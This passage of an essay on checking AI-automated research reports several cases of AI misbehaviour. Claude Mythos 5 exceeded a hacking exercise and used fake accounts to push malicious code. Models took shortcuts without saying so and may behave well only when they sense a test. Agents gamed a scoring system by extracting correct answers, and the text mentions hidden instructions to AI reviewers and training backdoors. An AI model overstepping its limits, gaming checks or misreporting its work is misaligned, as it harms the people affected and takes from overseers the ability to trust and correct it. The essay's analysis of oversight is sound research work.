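In another case, two expert organisations examined the same model and disagreed about what caused a difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

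XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or may have realised more often that they were being tested. Either could explain good behaviour in a test, but only better training gives much reassurance about behaviour outside one.

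Repeating the same test can't settle this. Researchers could make the test more realistic and see whether the good behaviour continues, or look in the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, just as Google's model took shortcuts without mentioning them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar problem with the alignment scores that companies publish. A high score may mean that a model is well aligned, or that it learned in training to do well on those particular tests.

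### Agreeing with a conclusion for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. It supports this with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm.

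In October, METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

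A reader who wants only the rating could treat this as confirmation, but the reason the risk is low matters for the next model. If training has made the models trustworthy, a more capable model trained the same way may also be safe, but if the models just can't do enough damage, the argument gets weaker with every improvement in capability. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a future report could still rate the risk as low after it had risen.

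The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR later had much more access when it reviewed a related question, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it still partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

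METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Other experts can't easily interpret the evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

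## Recasting research so that it is cheaper to check

Wei's answer keys and test cases make checking easy because somebody prepared them beforehand. Researchers can similarly prepare their own results to make them easier to check. The methods below differ in who does the extra work and how many later checks it makes easier.

| Method | Who does the extra work | When it gets reused | What people still have to judge |
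|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation with hidden test data | The organisers, once | For every method submitted | Whether the score measures the right thing |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | The authors, for each study | Whenever someone checks that study | Whether the plan was sensible and any departure from it justified |
| Complete run logs | Mostly software, during each project | Whenever someone audits that project | Which entries matter and whether any are missing |
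| Claims linked to evidence | The authors or an AI agent, for each paper | Whenever someone checks part of that paper | Whether the evidence really supports the claim |

### Hidden test data

For the invented paper, the organisers of a shared evaluation would label a set of test images, keep them private, and write one program to score every submission. Authors would submit their code and get back an accuracy. They couldn't leave out the images that crash their classifier, as the faulty scoring function did, or choose settings by looking at the test images. Reviewers would no longer need to check each paper's scoring code.

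A hidden test set gives less protection as people submit more often, because the highest score is increasingly likely to be inflated by luck (the winner's curse). With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of about 90%, the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers would score about one percentage point too high if their errors were independent. Real classifiers share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Organisers can limit it by capping submissions and keeping a second hidden set for the final ranking.

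### Plans fixed before the data are seen

Suppose a researcher could analyse an experiment in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't real. The chance that at least one finds such an effect is 64%. If the researcher commits to a plan with only one analysis before seeing the data, the chance is 5%. A reader can then compare the paper with the plan instead of guessing how many analyses the researcher tried.

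A plan can also stop researchers from lowering their standards afterwards. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which registered its measurements in advance, searched a large collection of papers for retracted ones. It reports that three checks of its own methods failed. In one, the researchers could confirm only 24 of 32 readings of how later papers used the retracted ones. That might have looked good enough without a threshold, but the check required 28.

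A dated plan for the invented paper could commit the researchers to 50 tuning trials for each method and ten new random seeds for the final comparison. But the images already exist and each run takes only hours, so they could run the experiment first and write the plan later. A dated plan is stronger evidence for a survey that nobody has carried out yet.

Reviewers also have to notice when a plan is missing. For one of the planted errors, Litvak removed a psychology paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all its measures. None of the AI reviewers asked about either.

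### Logs of every run

A log can answer questions about tuning that a paper leaves open. This one, shortened, is for the invented paper:

```text
run   method     threshold   seed   test accuracy
  1   baseline   -           7      89.8%
  2   new rule   0.10        7      89.5%
  3   new rule   0.15        7      90.1%
...
 51   new rule   0.40        7      91.2%
```

Even if the paper leaves it out, a reader can see within a minute that the new rule got 50 tries and the baseline got one, and that the authors could see the test accuracy while choosing the threshold.

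A log should include the commands that ran and their output. Recording these takes almost no human time, especially when an AI system does the research and every step already passes through software. Access to code and logs greatly helped the AI auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment. A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for a log, since Google's model often took shortcuts without mentioning them.

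Authors can leave runs out of a log that they keep themselves, so it is better if the computing system writes it. A reviewer can also compare the log with the bill for computing time. If the log lists 51 runs at 8 GPU-hours each, they used 408 GPU-hours, and a bill for 800 GPU-hours would need explaining. An AI agent's full log may be far too long for a person to read. A program can search it, but somebody has to know what to search for.

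### Blueprints

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a graph of how its claims depend on its evidence and assumptions. He took the idea from leanblueprint, a tool that divides a long formal proof into a graph of smaller statements. When Terence Tao and others formalised a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, contributors could use the graph to work on one lemma without understanding the whole proof.

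Ma's graphs have seven types of node. Claims, evidence and assumptions make up the argument. Definitions fix the meaning of terms, and questions mark what is unresolved. A risk is an objection to a particular claim. A synthesis node holds an argument whose premises work only together. The arrows between nodes also have types, such as SUPPORTS, CONTRADICTS and ADDRESSES.

A small blueprint for the invented paper could look like this:

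```text
E1 --+
E2 --+-- SUPPORTS --> S1 -- SUPPORTS --> C1 -- SUPPORTS --> C2
A1 --+

E3 -- ADDRESSES --> R1 -- CONTRADICTS --> C2
```

| Node | Type | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Evidence | Verified | The new rule scores 91.2% |
| E2 | Evidence | Cited | The baseline scores 89.8% |
| A1 | Assumption | Questioned | The authors tuned both methods equally well |
| S1 | Synthesis | Stated | With equal tuning, the 1.4-point gap reflects the methods |
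| C1 | Claim | Stated | The new rule beats the best existing method |
| C2 | Claim | Stated | It works by making the classifier ignore mislabelled images |
| R1 | Risk | Noted | Lower weights also slow training, which could explain the gain |
| E3 | Evidence | Missing | The result of giving random images less weight |

S1 combines the two scores and the assumption because none of them shows an advantage alone. A specialist in tuning could check A1 without reading the rest of the paper. A reviewer has added R1, which the authors plan to answer with E3, an experiment they haven't run yet.

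A claim's status moves from "draft" to "stated" to "supported". In leanblueprint, Lean checks whether a statement is proved. No tool can do that for most research, so "supported" means only that the author considers the claim settled. Reviewers can dispute this by adding a risk.

Ma's prototype also has about a dozen rules that trigger automatic warnings, including one for a claim marked "supported" with no arrow supporting it and one for circular support. If the authors marked C2 as "supported" now, the software could warn them that C2 rests on C1, which is not yet settled.

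The rules can't detect an assumption that nobody wrote down. If the authors left out A1, the graph would look tidier and produce no extra warnings. A reviewer would still need to know that unequal tuning is a common problem.

Ma lists several other limits:

- An author can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large node.
- People can generate a plausible but false blueprint, just as they can generate plausible prose.
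- A standard graph may favour one interpretation of an argument over others.
- The format suits research built from claims and evidence, and may suit interpretive or ethnographic work badly.
- Conferences might demand more work from authors without saving reviewers much time.
- Checking an argument doesn't replace reproducing the experiment.

He hasn't yet tested whether blueprints save time overall. If one takes an author five hours and saves each careful reader 30 minutes, it takes ten such readers to recover the time. If only three reviewers read the paper carefully, the total work rises by three and a half hours, although a conference short of reviewers might still find this worthwhile.

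AI could make blueprints faster to write. Ma's prototype lets an AI agent edit the graph, and *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a model to build similar graphs for 257 published papers. A graph built from a finished paper is likely to miss unstated assumptions, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs.

### A record of what readers have checked

Readers already do a lot of checking that nobody else sees. One person works through a lemma, another runs the code, and a reading group notices an unfair baseline. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a shared system that would record this work without replacing journals or conferences.

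Each record would name the claim, the exact version of the paper or code, what the reader checked and the evidence they found. It would also include their confidence, the effort it took, any conflicts of interest and any substantial use of AI. The system would grade the type of check on eight levels, illustrated here with the invented paper:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | "Useful for work on mislabelled data" |
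| 1. Comprehension | A summary of the six claims and their limits |
| 2. Claim check | A check of one step in the lemma |
| 3. Technical audit | A review of how the authors tuned the baseline |
| 4. Artifact execution | A run of the released program |
| 5. Reproduction | The reported results recreated from the same data and procedure |
| 6. Independent replication | A test of the rule on newly collected images |
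| 7. Downstream validation | Successful use of the rule in another project |

The levels prevent 50 quick notes from outweighing one careful audit. A higher level doesn't always mean more confidence, because a reader could run the program at level 4 and still know nothing about the tuning examined at level 3. The claim a check is linked to is therefore as important as its level.

Readers would record their judgments before seeing other people's, since visible opinions can influence later ones. The organisation running the system would verify readers' identities privately, but readers could publish under a pseudonym. Other researchers could cite these checks, which would give the readers some credit for their work.

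Zong and Zhang also want the system to direct people to the most useful checks. For a given claim, reader and type of check, they suggest a priority score:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost

Here "fit" is how well the reader's skills suit the task, "value" is how much it matters whether the claim is true, and "marginal gain" is how much this type of check would add. Suppose auditing the baseline takes five times as long as running the program again, but the fairness of the comparison is three times as uncertain and four times as neglected. If everything else is equal, the audit's score is 3 × 4 / 5 = 2.4 times the rerun's. These numbers are guesses, and Zong and Zhang say that pilot projects would have to estimate each term and test whether the rankings are any good.

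They acknowledge that people could flood the system with worthless papers that gain respectability just by being listed. They would admit papers after basic checks, ration expert attention separately, and label work that experts have not checked "no qualified evaluation recorded". Readers would also have to decide whose checks to trust, because a record of a technical audit shows what someone examined but not how well they examined it.

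### How well AI reviewers find errors

This preparation might be unnecessary if AI reviewers could find the errors in an ordinary paper. Researchers have tested them on both real and planted errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of published papers with serious errors that their authors had acknowledged. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool, PAT, on part of SPOT. PAT divides a paper into sections and uses more computing power on the hardest ones.

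Teo and colleagues used errors from withdrawn papers and also planted contradictions in sound ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted them in astrophysics and machine learning papers.

| Test | Errors | Share found by the best system |
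|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in 83 papers | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs, from SPOT | 89.7% |
| Teo and colleagues | Real errors in withdrawn papers | 16.1%, or 26.1% with looser matching |
| Teo and colleagues | Planted contradictions of a paper's main claims | Over 70% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted errors, eight fields | 71.6% |
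| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted errors, astrophysics | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted errors, machine learning | 81.1% |

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% on SPOT exaggerates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues used only errors in mathematics and computer science, where the best 2025 model was already strongest. Their grader was also more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded in the same way, found 55.2% of the errors. PAT used the same model and found about 26 of the 29 errors, compared with 16 for the single call, so much of the improvement came from how PAT organised the work.

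Real errors may be much harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues' system caught most planted contradictions of main claims but at most about a quarter of the errors in withdrawn papers. Subject matter could explain some of that gap, because the system was built for machine learning and the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics. The system used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model. The models in the other 2026 tests are also several months old, and current ones would probably do better.

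The instructions can matter as much as the model. In Zubeldia and colleagues' machine-learning test, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1% of errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 51.1% when given detailed instructions. In astrophysics, Claude Code was able to look up the cited papers but never did. A system that always opened them caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

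### The time spent on an AI's comments

A person who relies on an AI reviewer has to sort its real findings from false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, judging whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. This took them 469 hours, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism.

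In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, at a computing cost of four cents per error caught. At 9.5 minutes per comment, people would need roughly 81 hours to judge them all. That is eight hours per paper, longer than a typical journal review, and more than an hour per planted error caught. A reviewer would dismiss many comments in less time, and some of the others probably identify real problems that Litvak didn't plant. Even so, paying people to judge the comments would cost far more than the computing.

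False alarms have become less common. In 2025, only 6.1% of the errors reported by the best model on SPOT matched a known one. Later that year, in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a second AI pass to remove doubtful findings, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 that remained (83.2%). For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, under 10% of comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. Comments on the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

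### Errors that people missed

AI reviewers find mistakes that peer reviewers have missed. The 263 confirmed errors that Bianchi and colleagues reported were in papers that leading AI conferences and a journal had reviewed and published. Most were minor, but experts considered 86 more substantial. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers before their authors submitted them to the conferences STOC and ICML. Of the authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. The theorist Vijay Vazirani said it had found "a subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm. Authors whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to answer, but the respondents themselves accepted that these were errors.

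Kim and colleagues found that 60.0% of the criticisms from a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human had raised. A good AI reviewer is now clearly worth using to find specific mistakes.

### Shared blind spots and manipulation

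Authors can also raise the scores AI reviewers give a paper by having an AI model rewrite its prose just once, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). This breaks no conference rule, unlike hiding instructions to the reviewer in the text, which also raises scores. The result doesn't show that better prose would make AI reviewers miss a false lemma.

Even if honest authors run a public AI reviewer on their paper and fix everything it finds, any errors left are ones that this reviewer tends to miss. The paper improves, but if the conference then uses the same reviewer, a clean report adds almost no evidence that the paper is correct.

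Several models together can find more errors than one. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together caught 83.3% of errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. But agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made it worth only about two independent votes. If each judge misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time, nine independent judges would almost never all miss it, but two would both miss it 9% of the time.

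### Checking the checker

If a capable AI reviewer examines a paper, people can test whether the reviewer is reliable instead of checking every claim themselves, which is sometimes much less work. If a reviewer catches about 70% of errors, testing it on 320 planted errors would measure that rate to within about five percentage points. Preparing the errors at 15 minutes each would take 80 hours, or about half a minute per paper when spread over 10,000 similar papers.

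How much effort this saves depends on how closely the papers resemble those in the test and how closely their errors resemble the planted ones. People also have to repeat the test when the model changes or authors learn to satisfy it. The model may have no relevant track record for a single unusual paper, and building one could take longer than reviewing the paper.

How easily people can check an AI review depends partly on what the AI reports. When PAT, an AI reviewer, examined a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, it constructed a counterexample to the main theorem. A mathematician can check that counterexample without trusting PAT. A report that finds no errors gives people nothing similar to check, so its value depends entirely on the reviewer's record. AI audits of formal statements have the same limitation.

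AI's record is hardest to establish for the judgments that take specialists the longest. Zubeldia and colleagues left questions about missing controls and interpretation out of their test because these generally have no agreed right answer. Human reviewers also still raise different points from AI. Nguyen and colleagues found that humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those on novelty and the paper as a whole.

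### Spreading the cost of a specification

Turning a judgment into a fixed test means writing a specification, and somebody has to judge whether the specification is right. Kim and colleagues turned their scientists' ratings into a benchmark that people can use to test new AI reviewers without asking the scientists again. The benchmark took 469 hours of expert time, which comes to less than three minutes per use if people use it 10,000 times. Someone still had to decide that a good criticism is correct, significant and supported by evidence.

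The same arithmetic applies to the invented paper's baseline. A specialist might spend four hours deciding how to tune it fairly. If 2,000 later papers use the same tuned baseline, that is about seven seconds per paper. Even 400 hours would be only 12 minutes per paper, and the extra care would be worthwhile because any mistake would affect all 2,000. One paper's poor results for older image-similarity methods misled a field for years in this way.

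The expert time spent writing a specification for a one-off study can't be spread over other studies. For the study of cooled mouse brains, a specification could have required measurements of how fast the brain recycles molecules and makes new ones. But anyone able to write that specification would already have known what was wrong with the study, so it would have saved no expert time.

The invented paper's explanation is similar. Its authors could commit in advance to running the two experiments that test the rival explanations it names, and a program could confirm that they ran both. A specialist would still have to think of the fourth explanation, which involves images labelled "dog".

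## Which automated research people can review in volume

An AI system that writes papers like the invented one produces all six kinds of claim at once, and reviewers have to divide their time among them. A simple argument suggests which checks they will fall behind on:

1. Experts have limited time for checking.
2. Some kinds of output take far longer to check than others.
3. AI increases the output of every kind.
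4. Therefore, the share of output that people can check falls most where checking takes longest.

### Where the argument needs repair

Expert time can grow, but not as fast as AI output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June the company's coding agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Training a new specialist takes years. AI tools help existing specialists get through more work, as FactReview did for the students who used it, and some organisations limit what reaches readers instead. The largest preprint server, arXiv, recently capped individual submissions, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*

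Checking time varies widely between kinds of output. A reader can check a short formal statement in minutes, while First Proof's referees needed about 12 hours for each prose proof. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed more than 100 hours to carry out one research idea.

It is less obvious that AI increases every kind of output. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If "output" means good output, the third premise is doubtful for work like this. But someone still had to read those evaluations to judge them, so even poor output adds to reviewers' workload.

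The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the list leaves out. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week checking lemmas, at half an hour each, and another 100 checking baselines, at 20 hours each. Each week it can check 200 lemmas and five baselines.

| Papers arriving per week | Lemmas checked | Baselines checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 10% |
| 500 | 40% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.1% |

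The team falls behind on baselines first because it started with spare capacity for lemmas. Once it is behind on both, each further tenfold increase cuts both shares by the same factor. So the argument holds only while the team has spare capacity for the quick checks, or if programs take over those checks and their capacity keeps growing.

### A team with 400 hours a week

Ten full-time reviewers have 400 hours a week between them. The hours per check in this invented calculation are guesses:

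| Claim to check | Hours each | Number a team could check in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma, with a formal proof | 0.5 | 800 |
| Code | 1 | 400 |
| Reported accuracy | 2 | 200 |
| Baseline | 20 | 20 |
| Experimental design | 10 | 40 |
| Explanation | 15 | 27 |
| Whole paper | 48.5 | 8.2 |

Half an hour for the lemma is optimistic, since someone may also have to compare its definitions with the program. The 20 hours for the baseline include looking for a stronger method that the paper left out, choosing which settings to search and examining the results, but not computing time.

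The team could check 800 lemmas, but only 8.2 whole papers. Other assumptions change the second number by very different amounts:

| Change | Whole papers per week |
|---|---|
| The lemma has a prose proof that takes 12 hours to check | 6.7 |
| No change | 8.2 |
| The first three checks take no human time | 8.9 |
| Nobody needs the explanation, so the team skips it | 11.9 |
| Another group has already tuned the baseline and the team trusts it | 14.0 |
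| The last three checks take half as long | 15.4 |

Reducing the time for the first three checks to zero would save only 3.5 of the 48.5 hours. Formal proof has already replaced 12 hours of refereeing with half an hour of reading, so it can save little more here. Sharing one well-tuned baseline among many papers would save much more time.

These figures assume that any reviewer can do any check. If only two of the ten know enough to judge a baseline, they have 80 hours between them, enough for four papers. The other eight could finish the remaining checks on those papers in 114 of their 320 hours, so a tool that did all of the eight reviewers' work would not let the team review more papers. The team's output is limited by the necessary check with the fewest qualified hours available relative to the time it takes.

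At the pace of the students in Yue and colleagues' experiment, 400 hours would be enough to review about 250 papers unaided, or almost 970 with FactReview's reports, at about 25 minutes each. These reviews give much less confidence than slower ones, because 25 minutes is too short to retune a baseline. An organisation that says people have reviewed all of its AI-written research could mean quick reviews like these or thorough ones that take more than 100 times as long.

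### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who are hopeful about handing research to AI often argue that checking research is generally much easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then working on alignment (trying to make AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI, makes this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If alignment research is easier to check than to do, people could let AI do most of it and spend their own time judging the results.

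Leike gives examples from many areas to show that judging work is often easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a chess game that they couldn't play nearly as well. Customers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and companies judge employees in much less time than the employees spend working. His exceptions include food supplements, which are often poor because buyers can't test them without a laboratory, and signatures, since writing your own is easier than judging whether one is genuine.

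His main example from research is the NeurIPS conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take 12 hours in total. Even so, two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

The committees' 77% agreement is nearly the same result as the second committee rejecting about half of the papers the first had accepted, though it sounds much better. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and rejects half of those the other accepts, they agree on 75% of all papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on 62.5%, mostly because both would reject most papers. Agreement of 77% is therefore only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

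The comparison of 1,000 hours with 12 also depends on a person having written the paper. First Proof's referees took about 18 times as long to check a solution as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took to write one. Checking may still be easier than producing for the same person, but reviewing in volume depends on how quickly a person can check work compared with how quickly a machine can produce it.

The main argument against Leike's principle comes from computer science. Much of the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a class of problems called NP, which includes sudoku and many scheduling problems. Roughly speaking, a problem belongs to NP if people can quickly check a proposed solution. These problems are easy to check by definition, so they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

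Outside this class, checking something can be harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't clear whether a program stops, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. A computer can multiply two 400-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but someone who sees only the result has no practical way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the author also supplies the primes, the check is easy. Reviewers can likewise require an AI system to supply evidence that makes its output easy to check, when such evidence exists. A formal proof is one example, but no such evidence can rule out alternative explanations that nobody has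 thought of.

Claims that something is wrong are also easier to check than claims that nothing is wrong. Someone who finds a security hole in a program can prove it by breaking in, but no single demonstration can prove that the program has no holes. For the same reason, an AI reviewer's report that it found no faults is harder to trust than its report of a specific fault.

Programmers have held contests to hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code. Encouragingly, even a layperson can often understand the trick once somebody points it out. But the contestants reveal their tricks, whereas a flaw that nobody reveals or discovers can't appear in a list of examples. The known cases therefore probably make hidden flaws look easier to recognise than they are.

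### Work selected to pass the check

A check that works well on honest attempts may fail on work that someone has selected or optimised to pass it. Suppose a paper makes 120 claims, about the average in FactReview's annotated set, and a reviewer checks 12 of them at random.

If a careless author has made 12 errors, the reviewer has about a 74% chance of finding at least one and becoming suspicious of the rest of the paper. With the same amount of work, the chance falls to 10% if the paper has a single error that makes its main result look good. If the author also knows which claims reviewers usually check and the error is elsewhere, the chance is close to zero.

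If an AI system writes 1,000 versions of a paper and submits the one that an automated reviewer rates highest, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the reviewer can't detect, even if nobody intends this. The same applies to code resubmitted until it passes its tests.

Leike agrees that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code and find nothing wrong. If the code might be dangerous to run, Leike thinks it could be easier for people to rewrite it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. In that case, the same person would take longer to check the code than to write it.

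### Automating alignment research

Alignment research is a difficult test of this approach because people would use the results to decide whether later AI systems are safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that the work may be too large and urgent for people to do alone. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety still depends on slow, scarce human labour, safety could fall behind. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes the aim as keeping a developer's most powerful system within the range of capability that the developer knows how to make safe.

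Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research from conceptual research, such as arguments about how a future system might behave when nobody can correct it. Empirical work is easier to evaluate because people can test it with experiments. Reviewers of conceptual work often have only their own judgment of the argument to rely on, and alignment experts disagree about which arguments are good. He hopes that automating the empirical part first would help people automate the conceptual part safely.

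*Note on something from the superalignment section*, a reply to essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more sceptical about relying on evaluation. It argues that recognising bad papers isn't enough if the reviewer can't also tell acceptable papers from great ones. This matters most when AI produces many competent papers and people have time to follow up only a few.

Leike points out that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, as some people believe, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so purely human research would fail too. But people might be able to judge alignment research at its current pace and still struggle when AI produces it in volume. Human researchers produce fewer ideas, and they don't usually try thousands of versions of an argument on the same reviewer.

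### Nine Claude agents and a score

In 2026, Anthropic tested automated alignment research on a problem with an unusually clear measure of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

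The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The "best possible" accuracy is what the strong model reaches when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible accuracy is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chat responses people would prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their results and code.

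The comparison gave the agents more attempts. Two people working eight-hour days for a week have about 112 hours, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Part of the 0.97 could therefore come from selecting results that happened to suit the test data. The team tested this by applying two of the agents' methods to other problems, allowing changes to their settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the scores:

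| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than the weak teacher's baseline |

The best method scored 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline, so its success on the chat data was not just luck. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and it improved performance by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method described in the technical account had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best. The result is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they extracted the strong model's opinions too crudely, and they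 haven't yet tried more elaborate ways.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
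- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was right.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the tricks and disqualified the entries that used them. That required people to examine the methods, because the tricks looked like progress when judged by score alone.

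Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This supports Leike, who co-wrote the study. But they don't give the hours, and the comparison leaves out the considerable work of building tests that were hard to cheat. The automatic score covered every submission, but only two methods were tested on new problems and only one on a production model. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

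### Problems without a score

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) lists other parts of alignment research where progress is measurable. AI auditors can try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, and automated attackers can test the safeguards around it. But Leike reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results people struggle to score, even though his team spent much of 2025 working on them.

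Leike thinks AI could do useful research without good judgment about which ideas are promising. It could try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repeating experiments would expose lucky results but not faulty designs, and somebody has to decide what counts as interesting.

A reader's comment on the essay points out that judgment is hard to isolate. An agent that writes a long program also decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the code. If many copies of one model make the same poor choices, they can't correct each other as independent research groups might. A reviewer who checks only the steps labelled "judgment" would miss most of these choices.

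Leike also says that decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. If they take 5% and AI does everything else instantly, the team could work up to 20 times as fast. Those decisions would then take up all of its time, so any further speedup would have to come from making them faster.

### Whether research drifts towards what is easy to check

Automated research could gradually favour problems whose answers are easy to check, because AI systems learn faster from automatic scores and companies can show progress on such problems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's test of AI-designed evaluations fits this description, as does another METR test in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

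But METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach about 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Progress on open-ended work could therefore be fast even if it is slower than progress on checkable tasks.

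Measuring that progress is itself becoming difficult because it requires so much human work. If three people each spend 27 hours on a task to establish its difficulty, one test item takes 81 hours of skilled work, and 100 such items take 8,100. For some tasks in the updated test, METR only estimated how long people would need. Scores on open-ended tasks also depend on people's judgment. Researchers may therefore know least about AI's abilities on the work that is hardest to check, and a gap in their charts could partly reflect the limits of measurement.

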